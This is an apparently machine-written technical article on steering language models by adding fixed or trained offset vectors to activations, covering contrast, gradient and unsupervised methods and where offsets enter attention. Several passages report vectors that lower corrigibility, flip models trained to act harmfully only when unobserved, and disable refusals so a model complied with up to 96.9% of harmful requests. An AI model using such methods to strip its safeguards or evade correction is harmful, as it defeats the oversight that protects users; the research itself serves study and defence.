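# Steering a language model by adding learned offsets to chosen components

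## Weights, activations and bias terms in a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how input becomes output. Steering with offsets leaves the weights unchanged. Whenever the model runs, software only adds a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, to the model's intermediate results at a chosen point. The vector is the same for every input, and adding it changes the text the model produces.

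In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) had a model continue the words "I hate you because". The model produced an insult when unmodified, and a declaration of love when they added a vector computed from the prompts "Love" and "Hate". The method also works on harder tasks than changing tone. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained 28 such vectors on 500 mathematics problems, and the model's accuracy on 4,500 other problems rose from 46.3% to 70.9%.

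Engineers call an added constant of this kind a bias term, and "bias" here has nothing to do with prejudice. The basic operation in a neural network is

$$y = Wx + b,$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $W$ a matrix of weights and $b$ the bias. Doubling $x$ doubles $Wx$ and leaves $b$ alone. The vectors that appear while the model runs, such as $x$ and $y$, are activations: they differ from token to token, whereas $W$ and $b$ stay put. An offset is a fixed vector that someone adds to an activation, so it is the same thing as a bias term. With a strength $\alpha$ to scale it, the operation on an activation $h$ is

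$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha b.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the original model exactly. An offset added to the residual stream, the running sum at the centre of the network, is usually called a "steering vector".

### One token through a layer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a design but have different weights. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that Vakada's group used, has 28 layers. Each token passes through the stack as a vector of $d = 3{,}584$ numbers. The initial vector, $h_0$, is the token's entry in a lookup table of embeddings.

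Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads as units that each add their own vector to the stream. An offset is another vector added to the same sum.

A layer contains two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and each block takes as input a normalised copy of the stream. The common recipe is RMSNorm:

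$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \odot \gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$, $\gamma$ is a learned vector of scales and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Without normalisation, activations tend to grow or shrink exponentially with depth, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The stream itself carries on unscaled.

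Write $n$ for the normalised copy that enters the attention block. Each attention head turns it into a query, a key and a value:

$$q = W_q n + b_q, \qquad k = W_k n + b_k, \qquad v = W_v n + b_v.$$

The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one. A softmax converts these scores into attention weights $a_j$ that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$. This is the only step at which information moves between tokens. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer, each with an output of 128 numbers, and groups of seven heads share one set of keys and values. A matrix $W_{o,i}$ brings the output of head $i$ back to full width, and the layer adds everything to the stream:

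$$h' = h + \sum_i W_{o,i}\, z_i.$$

The feed-forward block then works on each token separately:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h' + W_{\text{down}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h')\big).$$

$W_{\text{up}}$ expands the vector to 18,944 numbers, one per neuron, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks the result to 3,584 again. (Qwen and Llama models use a gated version, SwiGLU, which multiplies two such expansions together before $W_{\text{down}}$. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

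After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is a list of logits, one score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities, software picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the end of the text.

### Where an offset can enter

Every sum in these equations has room for a constant. The sizes below are those of Qwen2.5-7B.

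| Place | With the offset | Numbers in one offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, before, between or after layers | $h + b$ | 3,584 |
| Query, key or value of one head | $W_q n + b_q$, and likewise for $k$ and $v$ | 128 |
| Output of one head | $z_i + b$ | 128 |
| Output of the attention block | $\sum_i W_{o,i} z_i + b$ | 3,584 |
| Neurons of the feed-forward block | $W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h') + b$ | 18,944 |
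| Output of the feed-forward block | $W_{\text{down}}\,\phi(\cdot) + b$ | 3,584 |

Some of these rows describe the same operation. If a model adds the feed-forward output to the residual stream unchanged, an offset on that output and an offset on the stream at the end of the layer give identical results. OLMo 2, for instance, normalises the output of each block before adding it, so an offset applied before normalisation is rescaled along with the rest of the output.

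Offsets on heads collapse in a similar way. Li's group add a direction $\theta_i$ to the output of each chosen head, scaled by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of that head's activations along the direction. However many heads they choose, the layer as a whole receives one constant vector:

$$b = \alpha \sum_i W_{o,i}\,(\sigma_i \theta_i).$$

They point out that one can compute this sum once, save it as the bias term of the attention block's output matrix, and distribute the edited model as an ordinary model file. They did this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

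Value biases belong with these. The attention weights sum to one, so adding $b_v$ to every value adds exactly $b_v$ to the weighted average, as Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025) show in *BEFT*. A key bias adds the same amount, $q \cdot b_k$, to every score for a given query. Adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax output, so the key bias has no effect. This argument assumes that the score does not depend on the positions of the two tokens. Llama and Qwen models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a key bias added before the rotation contributes a different amount at each distance and does affect the output.

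A query bias changes which tokens the head attends to, and an offset on the neurons passes through $\phi$, so both constants affect the stream in ways that vary with the input. An offset added directly to the stream changes it by the same amount for every input, and its effects vary only once later blocks process it.

A true bias term acts on every token the model processes, but Turner's group add their vector at only some positions in the prompt, which may be why they write "virtual bias terms" in quotation marks.

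### Missing bias terms and the parameter count

Steering could adjust existing bias terms in older models. BERT, an encoder model that researchers adapted to classification tasks, has a bias in every linear operation and normalisation step. Many later designs dropped nearly all of these terms, so steering has few to adjust. Huang's group treat Llama 2 as a bias-free model, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) notes that RMSNorm often has no bias either.

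Llama's choices have spread widely. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the standard open-source library of model code and counted 288 core blocks that one architecture takes from another. Llama supplied 80 of them, more than any other model. (Part of this pattern reflects how the library's maintainers write code, as he says himself.)

The use of bias terms has changed within the Qwen family. The first version followed Llama but added biases to the queries, keys and values to help the model extrapolate (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). Qwen2.5 kept these biases (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The Qwen team then removed them from Qwen3 and normalised queries and keys instead, to keep training stable (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has biases on its queries, keys and values, and also in the routers that send each token to a subset of its feed-forward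 blocks (*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, 2026).

An offset in a current model is usually a new parameter. A missing bias is equivalent to a bias of zeros, so adding one changes nothing until it is given other values. An offset is a new parameter even in Qwen2.5-7B, which has bias terms, because none of them are on the output of the feed-forward block, where Vakada's group put their offsets. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists dimensions for the 7B model that imply 4,608 query, key and value biases per layer, or 129,024 in total.

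Their count is easy to reproduce. One offset for each of 28 layers, with 3,584 numbers in each, makes

$$28 \times 3{,}584 = 100{,}352$$

trainable numbers, against about 7.6 billion for the whole model. That is one for every 76,000, or 0.0013%. At two bytes per number the offsets fill about 200 kilobytes and the model about 15 gigabytes. The offset for one layer has 3,584 entries, while the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ beside it has $18{,}944 \times 3{,}584$, close to 68 million. Running costs are negligible as well, since each layer performs one extra vector addition per token.

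### Other ways to change behaviour

Prompting puts instructions into the text without changing the model itself. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) recommends it as the first baseline to try. Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and may change every weight. LoRA freezes the weights and trains a small low-rank matrix beside each chosen weight matrix; in the comparison by Vakada and colleagues, its usual settings use 5 to 20 million parameters. A weight edit directly changes chosen entries of a weight matrix. Its rank-one form, $W + uv^\top$, adds the direction $u$ in an amount, $v \cdot x$, that depends on the input $x$, whereas an offset adds the same amount for every input.

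### Early history

Methods that change activations but not weights predate the fixed offset. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a small classifier for a topic or sentiment to OpenAI's GPT-2. For each new token, they computed which change to the stored keys and values would raise the classifier's score, took three to ten small steps in that direction, and then generated the token. The method already had a strength setting, which recovers the original model at zero. Unlike a fixed offset, the shift differed for every token and required new gradient computations each time.

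Work on bias terms came from a separate effort to make fine-tuning more efficient. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) froze all of BERT except its existing bias terms, which are under 0.1% of the parameters, and trained those together with a small classifier on top. On the validation data for GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the larger BERT model averaged 84.2 with this method and 84.1 when they fine-tuned the whole model. On the test data, it averaged 80.9, slightly below the 81.5 and 81.8 that other groups had reported for full fine-tuning.

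In a control experiment on the smaller BERT, the average score was 62.1 with every parameter frozen, 78.5 after training a random selection of as many parameters as there are biases, and 82.4 after training the biases themselves. Training almost any small set of parameters could therefore produce most of the gain, and choosing the biases added about four points. The key biases did not change during training, as expected from the softmax argument for a model without rotation. On a question-answering task, full fine-tuning overtook BitFit once there was enough training data. Ben-Zaken and colleagues took their results as support for the view that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge the model already has.

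The term "steering vector" was in use by 2022. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether adding one vector could make a frozen GPT-2 write out a given sentence. They started with a random vector and used gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible. With the vector added in the middle layers, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly. Each sentence needed its own vector. They also separately averaged the vectors of 100 negative and 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and found that adding the difference could change the description of a dessert from bland to tasty. Adding too much of it made the text repetitive.

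In 2023 two groups independently developed steering methods that needed no per-sentence search. In activation addition, Turner and colleagues ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the result to the residual stream, without any optimisation. Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention to make answers more truthful, using labelled true and false answers to choose which attention heads to steer and in which directions.

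Two years later, researchers returned to training offsets, this time for a whole task. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector at the end of every layer and trained only these vectors, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. They cite BitFit as related work and, like its inventors, wanted to know whether the model already had the skill before training. Vakada and colleagues used the same kind of vectors without known answers. They had the model answer each problem several times and treated the majority answer as correct.

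## How the offset vector is found

The least compute-intensive way to choose the numbers in an offset is to run the model on two kinds of text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Methods that use more compute treat the numbers as trainable parameters and adjust them by gradient descent. Their supervision ranges from a large set of checked answers to no labels.

### Contrast

Contrast needs one set of texts that shows a behaviour and another that lacks it. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activation $h$ at the same layer each time, and subtracts the averages:

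$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^-).$$

The offset vector is found by taking the difference of means. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a neural network for particle physics, calls this the most common way to build a steering vector in language models.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Three polite replies give $(4,1)$, $(6,5)$ and $(5,3)$, and three rude replies to the same messages give $(1,3)$, $(3,3)$ and $(2,3)$. The polite average is $(5,3)$ and the rude average is $(2,3)$, so the difference between them is $b = (3,0)$. Adding $b$ to a new activation $(2,4)$ moves it to $(5,4)$, on the polite side. Using a strength of $-1$ instead moves $(2,4)$ to $(-1,4)$.

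The second number changed by $-2$, $+2$ and $0$ within the three pairs, so its average change was $0$. A difference that recurs in every pair remains in the average. If the polite replies had also been longer, and length had added 2 to the second number each time, the vector would have been $(3,2)$ and pushed the model towards long replies as well as polite ones.

Activation addition, the 2023 method of Turner and colleagues, uses a single pair of prompts, such as "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The method pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at each position. This gives one vector per token of the padded prompts. The method multiplies these vectors by a coefficient, usually below 15, and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt. When a vector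 made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt was added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it.

A vector computed from a single pair keeps accidents of wording, because there are no other pairs to average them out. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs instead. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) makes each pair from a multiple-choice question with two options, appending the letter of one option in the first text and the letter of the other in the second. The two texts therefore differ by a single token, and $h$ is the activation at that token. Activations for "A" and "B" always formed separate clusters, so the effect of the letter itself cancels only if each letter is the desired answer about equally often.

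CAA produces one vector for one layer, and the software adds it at every token after the user's prompt. One vector was for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification by humans. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding it at a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a strength of $-1$ lowered it to 0.45. In the same test, the sycophancy vector failed to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer, which moved from 0.63 to 0.60. Computing a CAA vector takes less than five minutes on one GPU because it requires only forward passes.

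There is a mathematical case for averaging. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) includes a proof that the mean of the differences is the optimal vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones. With squared distance as the measure this takes one line: the $b$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big\| h(x_i^-) + b - h(x_i^+) \big\|^2$$

is the average of $h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$. But "optimal" here refers to distances between activations, and the text that the model goes on to write does not enter the calculation.

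In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a case where the model's text contradicted the answer letter before it. One of the CAA questions is about buried gold, and option A is to keep it secretly. The researchers appended "(A)", added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth without telling anyone. The activation at the letter comes from an answer that the researchers typed in, and it may not resemble the activations behind an answer that the model would write itself.

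### Gradient training

In gradient training, the researcher chooses a loss that depends on what the model writes, freezes every weight, and adjusts $b$ to lower the loss. The same $b$ is added at many tokens, so its gradient is a sum over them:

$$\nabla_b L = \alpha \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L.$$

Computing the right-hand side takes a backward pass through every layer above the offset, which contrast does not require. However, the optimiser keeps running statistics for only a few thousand numbers. The method can also be applied to more than one layer. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes 36 vectors, one for each layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, trained to make this model, which has had no chat training, act as an assistant.

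The plainest loss is the one used to train language models in the first place. Given an instruction $x$ and an example response $y$ that shows the behaviour, training minimises

$$L(b) = -\sum_i \log p_b(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $p_b$ is the probability under the steered model and $y_{<i}$ is the response so far. Subramani's group used this loss in 2022 to make GPT-2 reproduce one sentence per vector. With many responses that share a behaviour and little else, the vector has to encode the behaviour.

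Next-token loss only rewards good examples. Preference losses also use bad ones: each training item is a question $q$ with a response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. Cao's group call their version bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). It measures how far the offset has raised the probability of each response over the unsteered model's:

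$$L(b) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left( d\beta \log\frac{p_{db}(r_T \mid q)}{p_0(r_T \mid q)} \;-\; d\beta \log\frac{p_{db}(r_O \mid q)}{p_0(r_O \mid q)} \right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_0$ is the unsteered model, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may drift from it. Training sets the sign $d$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. When $d = +1$, training adds the vector, and the loss falls as $r_T$ increases relative to $r_O$. When $d = -1$, training subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as $r_O$ increases relative to $r_T$. The same vector should therefore work in both directions. Training starts from $b = 0$, where both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$.

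Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, object to the comparison with $p_0$. Steering often aims at text that the original model finds very unlikely, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, and a loss anchored to the original model resists exactly that. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two responses under the steered model alone. For an ordinary response $y$ and a response $y^c$ that contains the wanted concept, it maximises $\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$, where

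$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_b(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_b(y \mid x).$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ stops long responses from dominating. The weight $\beta^+$ is the gap between the two log-probabilities in the original model, with a minimum of 1. Training therefore promotes a concept more strongly when that model was less likely to express it.

A second term in RePS trains the same vector to suppress the concept. Here the intervention removes any positive component of the activation along $b$, so the amount subtracted varies by token, unlike a constant offset. At inference, Wu's group return to adding or subtracting a multiple of $b$. They also draw a random strength at each training step, which made training more stable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) proposes training the strength together with the vector.

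Reinforcement learning needs no example responses, only a way to score finished ones. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each against the known solution, and training makes the better answers more likely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives the update for offsets, with one vector per layer, all starting at zero. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $\bar r(x)$ the average reward over the $N$ answers sampled for that problem, then

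$$\nabla_b J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\;\nabla_b \log p_b(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the standard policy gradient, except that the derivative is taken only with respect to the offsets. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a weight of $+0.75$ and the other three get $-0.25$ each. If all four are correct, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. Sinii's group trained their offsets this way, and the gains were close enough to those of full fine-tuning to prompt follow-up work.

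### Training with few labels or none

A large set of paired examples is not always available. For example, someone who suspects that a model misbehaves on rare inputs may not know which inputs to collect. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests training the vector on a single prompt instead. Promotion steering uses gradient descent to find a vector that raises the probability of a chosen continuation of that prompt. Suppression steering lowers the probability of a continuation, such as a refusal, and mixed steering does both.

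One test used a model from Poser, a set that includes models trained to pick a harmful action only when the prompt implied that nobody was watching. The best vector was trained on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding it switched 93.4% of the benign choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of the harmful choices to benign ones. The Poser paper had earlier tested CAA under the same restriction, using only prompts with good behaviour, but the resulting vector produced harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted.

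These results come from the best vector, and the choice of training prompt mattered a great deal. In a test on refusals, the researchers trained 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B-it, each on one prompt. With the best vector, the model complied with 96.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test set, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained a single vector, adjusted its settings on a few validation prompts, and reached 93.1%. The Llama result makes luck an unlikely explanation for the high figures, but someone still has to check a vector's outputs before trusting it.

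MELBO drops the target text as well. It looks for a vector of fixed length $R$ that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form,

$$\max_{\|b\| = R}\; \sum_t \big\| h_t^{\text{late}}(b) - h_t^{\text{late}}(0) \big\|^2.$$

The idea is that a direction with large downstream effects probably switches some learned behaviour on or off. The objective doesn't determine which behaviour, so the method produces a batch of vectors that a person has to try out. When MELBO was used to look for a vector that disabled refusals, two of the 32 vectors did so.

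Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, replace this search with a linear approximation, which they call power steering. For a small offset $b$, the change at the later layer is roughly $Jb$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) contains the sensitivity of every late activation to every early one. Among offsets of a given length, the one that makes $Jb$ longest points along the right singular vector of $J$ with the largest singular value. Repeatedly multiplying by $J$ and its transpose finds this vector and the next few with about 15 forward passes of compute per pair of layers, which makes it practical to cover every pair in the model.

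Reinforcement learning can also work without known answers, using the majority voting method of Vakada and colleagues. The model writes $G$ answers to a problem, typically 32 to 64, and the most common one serves as the label. Answers that match the label earn $+1$ and the rest earn $-1$. The update then subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 48 of 64 answers match, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each majority answer gets a weight of about $+0.58$ and each other answer about $-1.73$. A run of 200 steps took under five GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for full fine-tuning.

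The method depends on the majority being right. Suppose there are $K$ possible answers, and let $\Delta$ be the probability that the model gives the correct answer minus the probability of its most common wrong answer. If $\Delta$ is positive and the $G$ answers are independent, then

$$\Pr[\text{the majority is wrong}] \;\le\; (K-1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{G\Delta^2}{2}\right).$$

The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. Here it limits the chance that one particular wrong answer gets as many votes as the right one. The factor in front is there because any of the $K-1$ wrong answers could do this.

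For $K = 5$ and $G = 64$, the bound is about 0.1% when $\Delta = 0.5$ and 22% when $\Delta = 0.3$. When $\Delta = 0.1$ it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The real error rate can be much lower than the bound. In a test on 64 mathematics problems, Vakada's group found that labels became more accurate as the group sampled more answers, and were more accurate where the model's answers agreed more.

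If the model's most likely answer is wrong, $\Delta$ is negative, and more votes make that answer more likely to win and become the label. Training then reinforces the mistake. Something like this may have happened on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, where the steered model answered 0 to all 49 questions about age gaps. On MATH-500, training without the correct answers did not measurably harm the offsets. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7% with majority votes and 75.5% with correct labels, a difference within the spread between training runs.

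### The dispute over contrast and gradient training

Cao and colleagues argue that gradient-trained vectors steer more effectively than contrast vectors because training directly adjusts the probability of what the model writes. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has warned against relying on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in activation space. Without that assumption, there is less reason to expect a contrast vector, which is a difference between average activations, to capture a behaviour.

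In the two-number model from earlier, the methods can give different vectors. Suppose later layers compute a politeness score from the activation, $s = h_1 + 2h_2$. Adding the contrast vector $(3,0)$ raises the score by 3. Gradient descent follows the slope of the score instead, and a vector of the same length in that direction, about $(1.34, 2.68)$, raises it by 6.7. Training finds a direction that the rest of the network responds to, while contrast finds the average difference between polite and rude texts. A trained vector can therefore be smaller for the same effect, which may disturb the network less.

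Defenders of contrast vectors reply that the extra freedom of trained vectors is a danger. A contrast vector averages differences between activations the model actually produced and isn't fitted to any goal, so it probably stays close to features the model already uses. A trained vector may point in any direction, including ones that lower the loss but rarely occur in ordinary text. Wu's group left plenty of room for such directions when it fitted 3,584 numbers to 72 training pairs for Gemma-2-9B. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) grants that trained vectors can give strong control, but lists more complex training, lower interpretability and more settings to tune among their drawbacks. It recommends first checking whether a simple contrast vector is enough.

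The most extensive comparison uses *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts per model layer, such as "terms related to apple trees". A language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a vector that adds the concept but ruins the text scores badly.

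| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Offset, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Offset, next-token loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Offset, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

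Offsets trained with next-token loss score two to four times as high as offsets computed as a difference of means, and offsets trained with RePS score another 7 to 14% higher. On the larger Gemma-3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the advantage of RePS over next-token loss shrinks to 1 to 3%.

The comparison is not quite even, because Wu and colleagues ran the three offset rows themselves and tuned each loss with 72 trial runs, but copied the first two rows from *AxBench*. ReFT-r1 is therefore a useful check, since it learns a direction by gradient descent and comes from the same set of experiments as the difference of means. It scores at least twice as high as the difference of means in every column except one, where it scores 0.630 against 0.322. The difference of means was also at a disadvantage because the texts with and without a concept answered different instructions, so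 they were not the closely matched pairs for which CAA was designed. Better pairs might narrow the gap, but it is wide.

*AxBench* also tests detection, in which the vector is used to recognise a concept in existing text. The difference of means is among the best methods on this test. This fits the two-number example, which showed that the direction that best separates two kinds of text need not be the best one for producing them.

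BiPO is trained by gradient descent but scores below the difference of means in three of the four columns, so the methods have no simple ranking. Wu's group attribute its low scores to its tie to the original model and cite other work in which it did poorly on large models. Size can't be the only obstacle, because *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes BiPO vectors that increased or decreased the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's tendency to seek a relationship with its user. BiPO may have worked there because a warmer tone departs less from normal chat than mentioning apple trees in every answer.

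Ayyub and Strand compared CAA with MELBO and power steering on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. MELBO and power steering both steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better between question sets. Neither method used examples labelled with the behaviour, so the sensitivity of the later layers seems to matter more than labels.

There is less evidence on side effects, and it is more mixed. The work on single-example vectors placed a false statement in Gemma-2-2B-it's answer and had the model continue from there. An unsteered base model assigned a higher probability to the text produced with some of the trained vectors than to the text produced with a CAA vector. But in a test of corrigibility on Qwen3-14B, the model often gave no clear answer to a two-option question when steered with large multiples of MELBO and power-steering vectors,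 which never happened with the CAA vector at any strength tried.

It is harder to test whether contrast vectors lie closer to the model's own features. In the two-number model, $(1,1)$ and $(5,-1)$ raise the score by 3, just as $(3,0)$ does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this point to real models, where the activation has thousands of dimensions and many of them barely affect the output. Infinitely many vectors then produce equivalent behaviour, so a vector's success at steering is no evidence that the model uses that direction.

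## Which component receives the offset

An offset that changes a model's behaviour when added at one point in the network can have no effect at another. This is clearest inside a single attention head, where the effect of a constant offset depends on whether it is added to the values, keys or queries.

### Values, keys and queries

For the current token, a head gives each token $j$ it can see a score, $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights $a_j$ that sum to one, so adding an offset $b_v$ to every value vector shifts the head's output by exactly $b_v$. Adding an offset $b_k$ to every key vector adds the same amount, $c = q \cdot b_k / \sqrt{d_k}$, to every score. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, so the attention weights don't change. For example, scores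 of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and adding 5 to each score gives the same weights.

An offset $b_q$ on the queries adds $b_q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ to token $j$'s score. This amount varies with $j$, so the attention weights change. The size of the change depends on how evenly the head was attending before. The derivative of a token's attention weight $a_i$ with respect to its own score is $a_i(1 - a_i)$, and with respect to another token's score it is $-a_i a_j$. Both are close to zero when one token has nearly all the attention. Raising a token's score by 1 takes its weight from 0.5 to 0.73, but only from 0.01 to 0.027. Huang and colleagues found that attention is mostly uneven in BERT and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. In OPT-1.3B, much of it goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. They conclude that a query offset has limited power.

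The cancellation for keys fails in models such as Llama and Qwen, which rotate queries and keys according to position (rotary position encoding). If $R_n$ is the rotation for $n$ positions and $m$ is the current position, the score becomes

$$s_j = \frac{q^\top R_{j-m}\,(k_j + b_k)}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

and the extra term $q^\top R_{j-m}\, b_k$ now depends on the distance $j - m$. The rotation acts on pairs of entries, and each pair contributes a cosine wave in the distance. A key bias in these models therefore makes the head favour some distances over others, by an amount that depends on the query. Pairs that rotate slowly contribute almost the same amount at every distance in a short text, so their part still nearly cancels. If someone adds the bias after the rotation instead, the extra term is the same for every $j$ and cancels completely.

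Huang and colleagues tested the three positions by training one kind of bias at a time, across all layers, on small datasets (1,000 examples for the sentiment task SST-2). The averages below cover nine scores on language-understanding tasks for BERT and eleven tasks for OPT, including classification, multiple choice and question answering.

| What they trained | BERT base | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
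| Value biases | 64.5 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| Query biases | 57.8 | 61.3 | 65.2 |
| Key biases | 53.5 | 47.1 | 52.0 |
| Nothing | – | 47.4 | 52.1 |
| LoRA | – | 68.4 | 72.2 |

OPT doesn't use rotary encoding, so its key biases should have no effect, and the scores are consistent with this. The small remaining differences presumably come from rounding. BERT doesn't use rotary encoding either, but it also required training a new classifier on top of the model. The 53.5 in the key row is therefore roughly the classifier's score on its own. Query biases add about 4 points to that score and value biases 11.

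The query biases did better than one might expect from the softmax argument, with gains of 13 to 14 points on OPT. The argument concerns small changes to the scores, but training can make a bias large. The value biases matched or beat LoRA on average with about a thirtieth as many parameters, but part of that lead comes from CB, a task with 250 training examples. On OPT-6.7B, the standard deviation of CB accuracy across training runs was 10.5 points.

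Key biases fell less far behind in Llama 2 7B, which uses rotary encoding. On the question-answering task SQuAD, value biases scored 89.4, query biases 88.0 and key biases 82.0. On OPT-1.3B, the corresponding averages were 78.6, 68.5 and 24.6. The smaller gap would be expected if key biases have some effect in Llama, but an unmodified Llama may also be better at SQuAD, and the comparison includes no untrained score to rule that out.

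A bias at the output of the attention block can replace any set of value biases, because the output matrix turns them into one constant vector. On SST-2 with OPT-1.3B, Huang and colleagues got 93.1% by training value biases and 93.0% by training output biases. The reverse replacement isn't always possible. In Qwen2.5-7B, groups of seven heads share their values, so each layer has only 512 value biases. These can produce only a 512-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional space of possible output offsets.

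How far a bias moves during training is a poor guide to how much it matters, because a parameter with little influence can move a long way without changing much. When Ben-Zaken's group trained all of BERT's biases and ranked them by how far they moved, the query biases moved further than the value biases. Yet value biases are the better choice on every BERT task in the comparison.

Huang and colleagues replaced it with a measure that also takes direction into account:

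$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{b_{\text{before}} \cdot b_{\text{after}}}{\max\left(\|b_{\text{before}}\|^2, \|b_{\text{after}}\|^2\right)},$$

averaged over layers. It picked the value biases on every task. But it can't rank the biases of a model that has none to begin with: if $b_{\text{before}} = 0$, then $\Delta = 1$ for any bias that training changes at all. For those models the practical advice is simply to start with the values.

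Training only BERT's value biases gave 58.5% on RTE, a small inference task, compared with 56.4% for training all biases and 57.5% for training every parameter. These three results are within the spread between runs. Training the same number of randomly chosen bias entries gave 50.4%.

### Choosing attention heads

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. An offset on one head's output has 128 entries. The output matrix maps it into a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so the choice of head determines both the layer where the offset acts and the directions in which it can move the residual stream.

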